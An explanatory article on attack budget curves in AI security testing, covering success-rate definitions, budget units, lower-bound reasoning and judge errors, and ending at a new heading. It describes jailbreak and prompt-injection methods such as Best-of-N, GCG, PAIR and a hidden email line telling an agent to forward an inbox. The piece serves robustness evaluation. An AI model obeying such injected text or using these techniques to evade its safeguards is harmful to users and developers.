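# Reading attack budget curves as evidence about model robustness

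## What an attack budget curve plots

An attack budget curve is a graph used in security testing of AI models. Its vertical axis shows the share of forbidden requests that an attacker gets a model to fulfil. Its horizontal axis shows how much the attacker uses of some resource, such as attempts, examples, computation, money or hours. Researchers draw these curves because language models seldom block every attack or let every attack through. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on the fortieth try, or after someone has worked on the wording for an afternoon. The idea predates chatbots. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told defenders to plot attack success against the attacker's budget in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mostly with image classifiers in mind. For images, the budget was how far the attacker could alter the picture.

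### Attacks, defenses and success rates

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. For example, a user who wants instructions for a weapon might present the request as a scene for a novel. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that an AI agent reads, meant to make the agent act against its user. An assistant sorting email, for example, might open a message with a hidden line telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the jailbreaker as a user defying the model's designer, and the injector as an outsider defying the user. The US standards agency NIST makes much the same distinction in its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), between "direct prompting attacks" and "indirect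 prompt injection".

A defense is anything meant to block an attack, such as safety training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or extra text in the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, one of the simplest, repeats the user's task after the untrusted material so that the model stays on that task. When people refer to the defense behind a curve, they mean the whole system under attack, including the model and its settings.

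No defense works against every attacker, so its builders need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For example, the attacker might be a stranger with an ordinary chat account who sees only the model's text, may send 100 messages, and wants one usable answer. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker can see the model's internals, only the scores it gives to possible outputs, or only the finished text. The threat model also limits what counts as a break. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the threat model may be useful research but does not refute the defense, because its builders never claimed it would withstand that attack.

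Within a threat model, attackers differ in how hard they try. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs written without regard to the defense under test, such as a list of last year's jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defense and can succeed far more often. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, Nasr and colleagues found that the benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two similar defenses, Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting. Their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

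Those percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), meaning the share of test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden behavior within a stated budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because ASR normally counts goals achieved, while the name suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed. If an attacker sends 100 variations of one request and only the last one works, the test case counts as broken even though 99 attempts failed.

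Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, divided successes by attempts rather than by requests. The study tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, each in six static disguises. Of the 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, 80 succeeded, an ASR of 0.17%. The ASR per request could be as high as 1.0%, six times the reported figure, if each success came from a different request. That is still far below the 8.52% that an adaptive search achieved on the same requests.

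ASR@k is the share of test cases broken at least once within a budget of k attempts. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) gives a figure of this kind, reporting that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when given 10 attempts. Readers should check the definition each time, because *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses nearly the same notation for the share of prompts that work on all k trials, which falls rather than rises as k grows.

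### A curve from ten requests

Suppose a tester tries each of ten forbidden requests on a chatbot up to 1,000 times, with small random changes of wording, and records the first attempt that gets a forbidden answer. The invented results below are sorted by that attempt number.

| Request | First broke at attempt | ASR at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 20% |
| C | 4 | 30% |
| D | 9 | 40% |
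| E | 20 | 50% |
| F | 45 | 60% |
| G | 100 | 70% |
| H | 210 | 80% |
| I | 480 | 90% |
| J | not within 1,000 | 90% |

The right-hand column, plotted against the middle one, is the curve. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, write the same construction as a formula. Let s_i(B) be 1 if any of the first B attempts on request i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. With n requests,

ASR@B = (s_1(B) + s_2(B) + … + s_n(B)) / n,

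and the curve is the set of points (b, ASR@b) for every b from 1 to B. It can never go down, since a broken request stays broken. It moves in steps of 1/n, so ten requests give nothing finer than ten percentage points.

Here are the same nine breaks on two horizontal axes. The upper axis is linear and the lower one is logarithmic, so steps of equal length along the lower axis multiply the budget by the same factor.

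```
ASR   Linear budget axis
90% |                        o--------------------------
80% |          o
70% |     o
60% |  o
50% | o
40% |o
30% |o
20% |o
10% |o
    +---------------------------------------------------
     1                       500                    1000

ASR   Logarithmic budget axis
90% |                                             o-----
80% |                                       o
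70% |                                 o
60% |                            o
50% |                      o
40% |                o
30% |          o
20% |     o
10% |o
    +---------------------------------------------------
     1               10              100            1000
```

On the linear axis of the upper plot, the curve rises steeply at the left edge, bends, and stays flat across the right half. Someone who saw only this plot would probably guess that the defense had stopped giving way. On the logarithmic axis of the lower plot, the curve climbs at a nearly steady rate, with each doubling of the budget breaking about one more request, and the flat part shrinks to the last tenth. Both plots are correct. The linear axis suits a question about the next few hundred attempts (here, the last 520 attempts per request broke no more requests), and the logarithmic axis suits a question about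 attackers whose resources differ by factors of ten. Published curves use both axes, so the axis is worth checking before interpreting the shape.

A curve also shows how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given ASR. The attack succeeds on half the requests within 20 attempts and on nine tenths within 480. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts at which the ASR reaches a chosen level τ, as a measure of robustness in its own right.

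### Four ways to spend a budget

The tester in the example used the whole budget on retries. Best-of-N, the standard attack of this kind, tries random variations of a request until one succeeds or it has made N attempts. Its curve has the number of attempts on the horizontal axis.

An attacker can add examples within a single prompt by filling it with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies. Each dialogue is called a shot, and the attacker hopes the model will continue the pattern. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a version with twenty shots in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

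Optimizing means searching for a wording that works. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) improves a suffix step by step using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a request to another.

An attack budget can pay people by the hour to devise attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

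The horizontal axis is harder to define than it looks because there is no fixed rate for converting between attempts, shots, optimization steps and hours of a person's time.

### One attack, one defense, one test set

An attack budget curve depends on the attack, the defense, and the set of test cases, and changing any of them produces a different curve. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that a budget curve describes the attack generator and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a success), and that it is "not a model-only property". People often forget this and speak of "the model's curve".

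He and colleagues ran eleven attacks under the same conditions, and their results show that the curve depends on the attack. One of the attacks, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), uses an attacker model to grow a tree of candidate prompts and cut the weak branches. Against the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP had broken 60.5% of requests after 5 calls to the model, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The model and the requests were the same throughout, so neither curve measures the model alone.

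Comparisons between defenses also depend on the attack. Under tree search, Franco found Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 about equally breakable, at 8.52% and 8.75%. Under a one-shot attack that only rephrases the request persuasively, Fable 5.1 looked much weaker, at 7.63% against 3.00% for Opus 4.8. Franco used a different attacker model in the later round, so part of that gap may come from the attacker rather than the targets.

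The test set matters as much but gets less attention. Tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 18.6% of the child-safety requests in Franco's collection, more than double its rate across all categories. A test set with a larger share of those requests would have raised the overall success rate, even with the same model and attack. A test set can also be so bad that a high success rate on it is no evidence of a weak defense. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of requests without a jailbreak. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps.

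### Why the curve is a lower bound

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attack within the threat model gets a forbidden answer, and the judge was right to count it, the defense has a weakness regardless of what later experiments find. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on attacks that work by paraphrase, calls successful attacks "unambiguous evidence of vulnerability" and asks that researchers report failed ones together with the search that produced them. On its own, a failure shows only that this search found nothing at this budget. This is an old point in work on image classifiers, where *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that when an attack fails, a stronger one may still exist.

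Request J in the toy table is an example of this. A thousand random rewordings did not break it, but a patient person might break it in three messages, and the table gives no evidence about whether they could.

The argument can be put exactly. Fix the defense, the test set and the threat model. Write S_a(B) for the share of test cases that attack a breaks with budget B, and S*(B) for the share that the best permitted attack would break with the same budget. Since a is one of the permitted attacks,

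S_a(B) ≤ S*(B) for every B.

The measured curve is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, apart from sampling noise and judging errors. Carlini and colleagues make the equivalent point for defenders, that adaptive attacks give an upper bound on robustness. The measured curve does not show how far above it the true curve lies.

Testing more attacks tightens the lower bound. When two curves use the same defense and test set, the higher one at each budget gives the bound. For He and colleagues' Llama model, this is 60.5% at 5 calls, from TAP, and 96.0% at 100 calls, from Best-of-N. Counting a request as broken if either attack broke it raises the bound further, but the calls for both attacks then count toward the budget, which moves the point to the right.

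Failed attacks can be evidence of robustness, but how much a low curve should reassure anyone depends on how good the attacker was. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", one that requires showing that no attack works, and they hold that the failure of serious adaptive attacks can justify believing in a defense. They object to weak attacks, and give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an adversary who looks for it may well find it.

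### Why one figure is not enough

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) imagines an attacker who wants a libelous story about a well-known person and tries two models. The first model writes it at the first request, and the second refuses nine times before giving in on the tenth attempt. At a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%. But the first model's curve is at 100% from the start, while the second's stays at zero through the ninth attempt and then jumps to 100%. The ASR at a single budget leaves out what older branches of security call the work factor, the effort an adversary must expend to get in.

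Reporting ASR@1 would separate these two models, but it would not distinguish the second from a model that resists a million attempts. Any single budget hides some difference of this kind. Comparing figures from different budgets is even more misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a method that samples a model under many output settings scored 89% with 392 responses allowed per request, while GCG scored 31% with only one. Both figures may be accurate points on their own curves, but comparing them tells a reader very little about which attack is stronger. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) is about variation among versions of one attack, but its description of single ASR values as incomplete rather than wrong is fair in general.

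People who draw these curves mostly want to know how hard a defense is to break, measured by the budget an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of requests. They also want to know whether some requests would resist attack at any budget. The flat stretch at the end of the toy curve could mean that no attack would succeed on request J, or only that random rewording never would. Finally, they want to know what a larger budget would do, because a defense tested with a thousand attempts per request may face attackers who can make a million.

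## How attacker budget is measured

A budget measured in steps depends on what counts as a step. GCG tests many small changes to its suffix before keeping one, so a single GCG step can involve hundreds of evaluations of the target model. A step with a ready-made template, a fixed text into which the attacker pastes the request, needs only one evaluation. Ten steps of each attack cover the same distance on the budget axis, even though GCG uses far more evaluations. Other units also miss some differences between attacks, and changing the unit can change which attack looks stronger.

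### Calls and tokens

He and colleagues measure attacker budget in calls to the target model, meaning answers the attacker gets from it. The count includes refusals, blocked answers and any calls the attack uses to warm up. Every attack that works from the model's text alone has to call the model, and an outsider can count those calls. Providers also limit the rate of calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

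This unit leaves out work that the attacker does elsewhere. ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite a request and set it in a scenario, needed an average of 2.5 target calls per request against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while PAIR needed 28.5. But ReNeLLM filters each rewrite before sending it to the target, and if a rewrite fails the check, the attacker's model tries again, up to ten times. To reach a given success rate, ReNeLLM generally used fewer target calls than PAIR but more calls to the attacker's own model. Which attack is preferable depends on whether the attacker is more worried about account suspension or computing costs. The unit can leave out even more when an attack alters a model's internals. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack that needs about two counted queries per success, plus some 32 internal passes through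 the model.

Calls also vary in length, which is a reason to count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) studies an attack that becomes more effective as the surrounding text gets longer, so an attacker with a fixed number of tokens must choose between longer prompts and more attempts. With 10,000 tokens, the best prompt length was 1,000 tokens, enough for about ten attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it was 10,000, enough for about five, so counting attempts would make the larger budget look smaller. These totals include only the target's tokens, so they would understate the budget of an attack that relied on a second model.

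Token counts per query, in turn, leave out the number of queries. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots ASR against mean tokens per query and finds that PAIR is effective but uses many tokens per query, while ReNeLLM uses far fewer. ReNeLLM therefore looks efficient when measured by target calls or tokens per query, but inefficient when measured by calls to the attacker's model.

The unit can even change how an attacker should use a single attack. Someone retrying a request can write a new variation each time, or resend the same one and hope for a different random answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that if both use the same amount of budget, the attacker should only send new variations. Measured in computation, a new variation uses more, because the model has to process a new prompt before it can start answering, and it can reuse that work for further answers to the same prompt. If processing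 the prompt takes as much computation as generating one answer, the best number of answers per prompt is about four, according to the paper's fitted model.

### Computation per step

Ehghaghi and colleagues convert every part of an attack into FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication), so that gradient steps, rewrites and plain retries can be plotted on the same axis. Unlike hours of computer time, this count doesn't depend on how fast the hardware is. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes about 2NL FLOPs. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many.

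The study compares GCG and PAIR with JailBroken, an attack that picks at random from eight known templates. Write N_M, N_A and N_J for the parameter counts of the target, the attacker's model and the judge. The cost of one step is then

- for a template, 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J, where L_gen is the length of the target's answer and L_J the length of the text the judge reads;
- for PAIR, the same plus 2·N_A·L_A, where L_A is the length of what the attacker's model reads and writes;
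- for GCG, the template cost plus (128 + 3)·2·N_M·L_opt, where L_opt is the length of the request with its suffix.

The 128 in the last line is the number of candidate suffixes that GCG tries at each step. The 3 covers the backward pass and some overhead.

The table below applies these formulas to a target with 7 billion parameters and gives the results in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs). It uses 250 tokens for the answer and 100 for the request with its suffix, which are typical lengths in the study. For PAIR, the table also assumes 1,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter attacker model.

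| Part of one step | Template | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a better suffix | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| Rewriting the request | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Target's answer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total before judging | 3.5 | 17.5 | 187 |

Excluding the judge, one GCG step uses about as much compute as 53 template attempts. The judge adds the same amount of compute to all three columns, which makes that ratio considerably smaller.

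### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot risk, their name for the attack success rate within a given number of steps, against the average computation per request up to that point. An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average.

Suppose that each step takes 10 TFLOPs and the attacker may take two steps on each of four requests. The attack succeeds on one request at the first step, succeeds on another at the second, and fails on the other two. After one step, the curve is at 10 TFLOPs per request and 25% risk. After two, the attacker has used 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 70 TFLOPs, an average of 17.5 per request, and the risk is 50%.

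The main summary figure is compute to 50% risk, the average computation at the first budget where at least half the trials have succeeded. In this example it is 17.5 TFLOPs. The average includes requests that the attack never broke, so the computation per successful break is higher, at 35 TFLOPs.

The other summary, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation. That formula gives the curve's average height, which has no units, but the paper reports efficiency in risk per TFLOP, so it must have divided by computation a second time. The published numbers fit this reading. GCG broke every request on one undefended model and needed 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. A straight line from zero to 100% has an average height of 0.5, and 0.5/59.3 is 0.0084, the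 efficiency in the paper. The measure also depends on when the testers stop, because further failed attempts lower it.

### Results for ten models

The study covered four training stages of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Qwen3 models. The test cases were 200 forbidden requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public benchmarks. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds and at most ten steps. The researchers tested one of the Qwen3 models only with suffixes they had optimized on a different model.

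Some of the HarmBench results are below. Each cell gives compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, then ASR after ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |
| Tulu3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached; 31% | not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
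| Tulu3-8B, final version | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rises about 20-fold under GCG and 2.8-fold under templates from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. These two ratios are weak evidence for Ehghaghi and colleagues' conclusion that scale protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little, though the conclusion may be right.

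Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a bigger model. The larger Qwen has about 15 times as many parameters as the small one, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. GCG's search would therefore have used about 15 times as much compute even if the attack had succeeded after the same number of steps on both models. By the formula, the search in one step against the 7B model takes at least 147 TFLOPs, even for the shorter prompts in the study, so 399.7 TFLOPs covers fewer than three steps per request on average.

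A different problem with the 2.8-fold rise is that it includes the judge's compute. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that runs at every step, and its compute does not depend on the size of the target. The half-billion-parameter Qwen uses about 0.25 TFLOPs per answer, so judging must account for most of its 8.2 TFLOPs. The exact share is unclear because the paper gives the judge's input as roughly 2,000 tokens, which would take 32 TFLOPs per step, more than the whole reported total. An input of about 500 tokens would fit. On that assumption, 8.2 TFLOPs covers one attempt and 22.8 covers about two, and the target's compute rises from 0.25 to about 7 TFLOPs, nearly 30-fold. The gap between the two ratios would then come mostly from including the judge, which an attacker who reads the answers in person does not need.

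The success rates are better evidence that model size helps more against GCG than against the templates. After ten steps, GCG's success rate is 99% on the small model and 73% on the large one, while the templates' success rate is only five points lower on the large model.

### When the ranking reverses

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Its ASR is lower than Qwen3-4B's under PAIR (75% against 98%) but higher under GCG (67% against 36%), so a tester who ran only one of these attacks would reach the wrong conclusion about how the model fares under the other. The same reversal appears on JailbreakBench, but this is only partly independent confirmation because some of its requests come from HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language and left the model exposed to GCG's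 odd strings.

The PAIR figures also need some caution because the judge was given PAIR's rewritten prompt but not the original goal, so a rewrite that had become harmless could still count as a success. In one of the paper's own examples, a request about pirating files without getting caught became a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge still labeled the answer unsafe.

The compute axis does not cause this reversal. Both models have 4 billion parameters, so a step of a given attack takes about the same compute on either, apart from differences in answer length. For two targets of equal size under one attack, converting steps to FLOPs mostly relabels the axis. Tulu3 is another example. Between supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and the final version, the templates' ASR rises from 50% to 90% and compute to 50% risk falls by half. By both measures, the later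 model is easier to break.

Counting FLOPs is more useful when the attacks differ. Against Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests within ten steps and templates on 86%. Templates reached 50% risk with 21.2 TFLOPs, about two thirds of what PAIR needed. An attacker who wants nearly every request answered would choose PAIR, but templates would take less compute if half were enough.

A single compute figure also averages over very different requests. When Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was attacked with templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end.

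### Ten steps is a short attack

In the table, "not reached" means that fewer than half the requests broke within ten steps. Ten steps is a very small budget for GCG. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran GCG for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, settings they adapted from the original attack. That allows 256,000 candidates, compared with 1,280 in ten steps with 128 candidates each. Ehghaghi and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B under GCG therefore covers about the first 0.5% of a full-length search, and is weak evidence of what the rest of the search would have found.

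Stopping GCG early probably also lowers its rank among attacks. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, GCG never beat PAIR on any model tested with both. In Boreiko and colleagues' full-length runs against ten older models, GCG averaged 28% and PAIR 13%. The models, judges and versions of PAIR also differed, so the budget may not explain the whole change. Still, a ten-step limit hurts an attack that changes one token per step much more than one that rewrites the whole request each time.

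A cutoff can also distort comparisons between defenses. Boreiko and colleagues tested filters that reject unnatural-looking text, using an attack that changes a suffix at random and keeps the changes that improve it. Against Llama2-7b, the attack eventually succeeded on 62% of requests with either of two filters in place. The median computation was about 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs with one filter and 2.3 × 10^17 with the other, roughly 4.5 times as much. A tester who stopped at 10^17 FLOPs would probably have reported that the second filter was much stronger. Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation gives a false sense of robustness.

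### Money and people's time

An attacker's costs can ultimately be expressed in dollars, but the figure depends on whether the attacker uses their own machine or a commercial service. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), a paper about overloading AI services, calculates the cost of an attack on the attacker's own machine by multiplying computing time, power and the price of electricity. For an attack through a commercial service, it adds up the cost of input and output tokens at the provider's rates. The first method leaves out the cost of buying the machine, and the second gives a different result whenever the provider changes its prices, even if the model is no easier or harder to break.

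Neither method includes the work of inventing the attack. *The Trojan Example* (2025) reports that its template-based jailbreak cost under two cents in fees with GPT-4o as the target. On most targets, the template succeeded at the first attempt on more than 70% of requests, which the paper attributes to the template's structure rather than to extensive searching. The two cents do not cover the work of designing the template, which is the valuable part of the attack.

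The AI safety organization FAR.AI has published dollar figures for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a broad range of forbidden requests in a domain. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if its ASR is above 75% in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could report only a minimum cost for each. All the attacks were static, and the minimum applies only to this kind of search.

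The random search drew on 67 techniques that the team had collected from papers, code repositories and online forums, then adapted and tested. An attacker without that collection would have to build it or find someone else's. Skill also affects how much effort an attack takes. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (about 6%). An hour of an expert's time clearly achieves more than an hour of a beginner's, so hours of work, though a natural unit for this kind of effort, don't fully measure it.

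### Fixed and marginal costs

An attacker does some of the work of an attack once, such as developing a template, and repeats the rest for each request, such as sending the template to the model. Most budget axes record only what happens during the test, so they omit the work of developing a template beforehand, and using it appears to take almost no effort.

FLOP counts can also leave out the work of preparing an attack. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack using zero FLOPs. Their totals include the target, the judge and any helper models when these are part of the attack, but they acknowledge that two of their five attacks start from prepared texts, and the totals don't show how much work went into those texts.

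An attacker can also run the compute-intensive search on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. The search then makes no calls to the target. If the surrogate has half a billion parameters and the target 8 billion, each step also takes about a sixteenth as much computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested such transfers on Qwen3-8B and got an ASR of 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench. They name Qwen2.5-0.5B as the surrogate in their results, but an 8-billion-parameter Tulu3 model in their description of the setup, which would have saved almost no computation per step. In either case, a suffix that transfers may work on many targets, and the attacker runs the search only once.

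In an invented example, one attacker spends 40 hours at $50 an hour on a template that works for every request in a domain, then pays 2 cents per use. Another runs an automated search from scratch for each request, at $1 a time. For n requests, the first pays $2,000 + $0.02n and the second pays $n.

| Number of requests | Template, cost per request | Search, cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000.02 | $1.00 |
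| 100 | $20.02 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | $0.22 | $1.00 |

The search is cheaper than the template for fewer than about 2,040 requests and more expensive beyond that. A budget curve that counts only fees would put the template at 2 cents per request and the search at $1, regardless of volume. That curve would be right for someone who copies the template from a public forum, because another person has already paid the fixed cost.

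The developer can raise the attacker's cost per request by blocking the template. If the developer blocks it after 500 requests, each request has cost the template's inventor $4.02, four times the cost of searching. Boreiko and colleagues make a similar argument for excluding ready-made attacks, since developers are likely to patch them in newer models. The number of requests that share the fixed cost therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices the attack, which no test of the model alone can measure.

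## How success is judged, and how judging errors bend the curve

A long test can produce millions of outputs, too many for people to read, so the judge is usually a program. People check only a sample or the outputs that the program flags as harmful. The program's mistakes then affect the curve.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest automated judge searches an output for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts a success if it finds none. A trained classifier scores how harmful the output looks. Researchers can also have a general language model grade the output against a written rubric. The widely used StrongREJECT rubric covers whether the output refuses the request and how specific and convincing it is.

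Human reviewers need a definition of success too. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) counted any output with information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if it was incomplete. A reviewer who required usable instructions would have counted fewer successes. For some tasks, such as math problems, a program can compare the answer with a known solution. This leaves little room for opinion, but few dangerous requests have an answer that a program can check.

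The choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a phrase search, a classifier and a StrongREJECT-style rubric. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% by phrase search, 62.7% by classifier and 2.7% by rubric. When the researchers read 50 of the outputs, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The rubric was more lenient than the classifier on an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, where ASR was 37.3% by rubric and 0% by classifier.

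Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real successes that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for a dedicated classifier. Three general language models acting as judges had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The judge with the lowest recall would leave most of the real successes out of an attack budget curve.

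Precision measured on one set of outputs may not hold on another, because it depends on how common real successes are. Suppose a judge catches 97% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half the outputs are harmful, 99% of its flags are correct, but if one in a thousand is harmful, only about 9% of its flags are correct. Harmful outputs tend to be rare in long runs of repeated attempts, as in the second case.

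### How repetition multiplies false positives

Let f be the chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless output. The chance that it makes no mistake on one such output is 1 − f. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it makes none in N attempts is (1 − f)^N. A request that the attack never truly breaks therefore gets at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this is 63%. A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless outputs would mark most of the unbreakable requests as broken.

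| Error rate per output | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

False curves caused by judging errors rise smoothly, as real ones do, so their shape doesn't distinguish them. If the judge makes a tenth as many errors, the same rise still occurs, but at ten times the budget.

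When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, the results varied widely by judge. The share of requests counted as broken was 100% by phrase search, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the rubric, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. Some outputs counted in the higher figures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

This kind of error favors attacks that make many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 6,642 outputs. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. The paper also reports that judges did little better than chance on average. They would probably do better over a whole run, because people labeled only outputs that another judge had flagged,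 which excluded most of the easy refusals.

Multiplying by precision can overcorrect, since a request may have several flags and needs only one of them to be real. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) takes this into account. Two people graded 400 flagged outputs and agreed with 59% of the flags from single attempts. For repeated sampling, they graded the doubtful cases, in which the judge had flagged only one output for a request, and agreed with 54%. If a share q of flags is correct, the chance that at least one of m flags is real is 1 − (1 − q)^m, so with q = 54% three flags give 90%. Against the small model Gemma 3 1B, the correction lowered the ASR@50 of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts by genetic search, only from 96% to 95%. ASR@1 fell from 61% to 48%. (It should have fallen further, because 59% of 61% is 36%.)

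This correction's weak point is that it treats mistakes on the same request as independent. If the model never truly answers a request, every flag on it is false, however many there are. The correction is therefore least reliable for the hardest requests, which matter most at the right-hand end of the curve.

*The Great Pretender* proposes calling the judge several times on each output and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes mistakes caused by randomness in the judge, but not those it makes every time. A panel of different judges has a similar limitation, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. That paper's more useful advice is to keep attacking after the first flag and collect several flagged outputs for each request.

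### Runs that stop too early

Many attacks stop at the first flagged output to save computation. If a person later rejects that flag, the request counts as unbroken, even though further attempts might have broken it. If they would have, the judge's false positive makes the curve too low.

Suppose each attempt on a request has a chance p of a real success that the judge flags, and a chance f of a false flag. The run ends at the first flag, which is real with probability p/(p + f). After human review, the chance that the request counts as broken within N attempts is

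p/(p + f) × (1 − (1 − p − f)^N).

The true chance of a break is 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming the judge misses no real successes. With p and f both at 0.1%, the reviewed and true figures are almost equal at 100 attempts. At 1,000, the reviewed figure is 43% and the true one is 63%. By 10,000, the reviewed figure has leveled off at 50%, while the true one is almost 100%. The stopping rule alone causes this leveling off, which could be mistaken for a limit on the attack.

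Hughes and colleagues think this happened in their Best-of-N tests. Their runs stopped when GPT-4o, acting as judge, flagged an output, and people then reviewed every flag. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large budgets. The researchers attribute both plateaus to flags that human graders overturned, and say the plateaus give a false impression of a limit on performance. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require continuing the runs from where they stopped, which the researchers propose as a next step.

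They had tried to prevent false stops by ignoring flagged outputs that were 50 words or fewer, mostly repeated the request, or contained phrases showing that the model was trying to decode the scrambled text. Such filters reduce f, but a length limit can also discard short harmful answers.

### The same outputs under two judges

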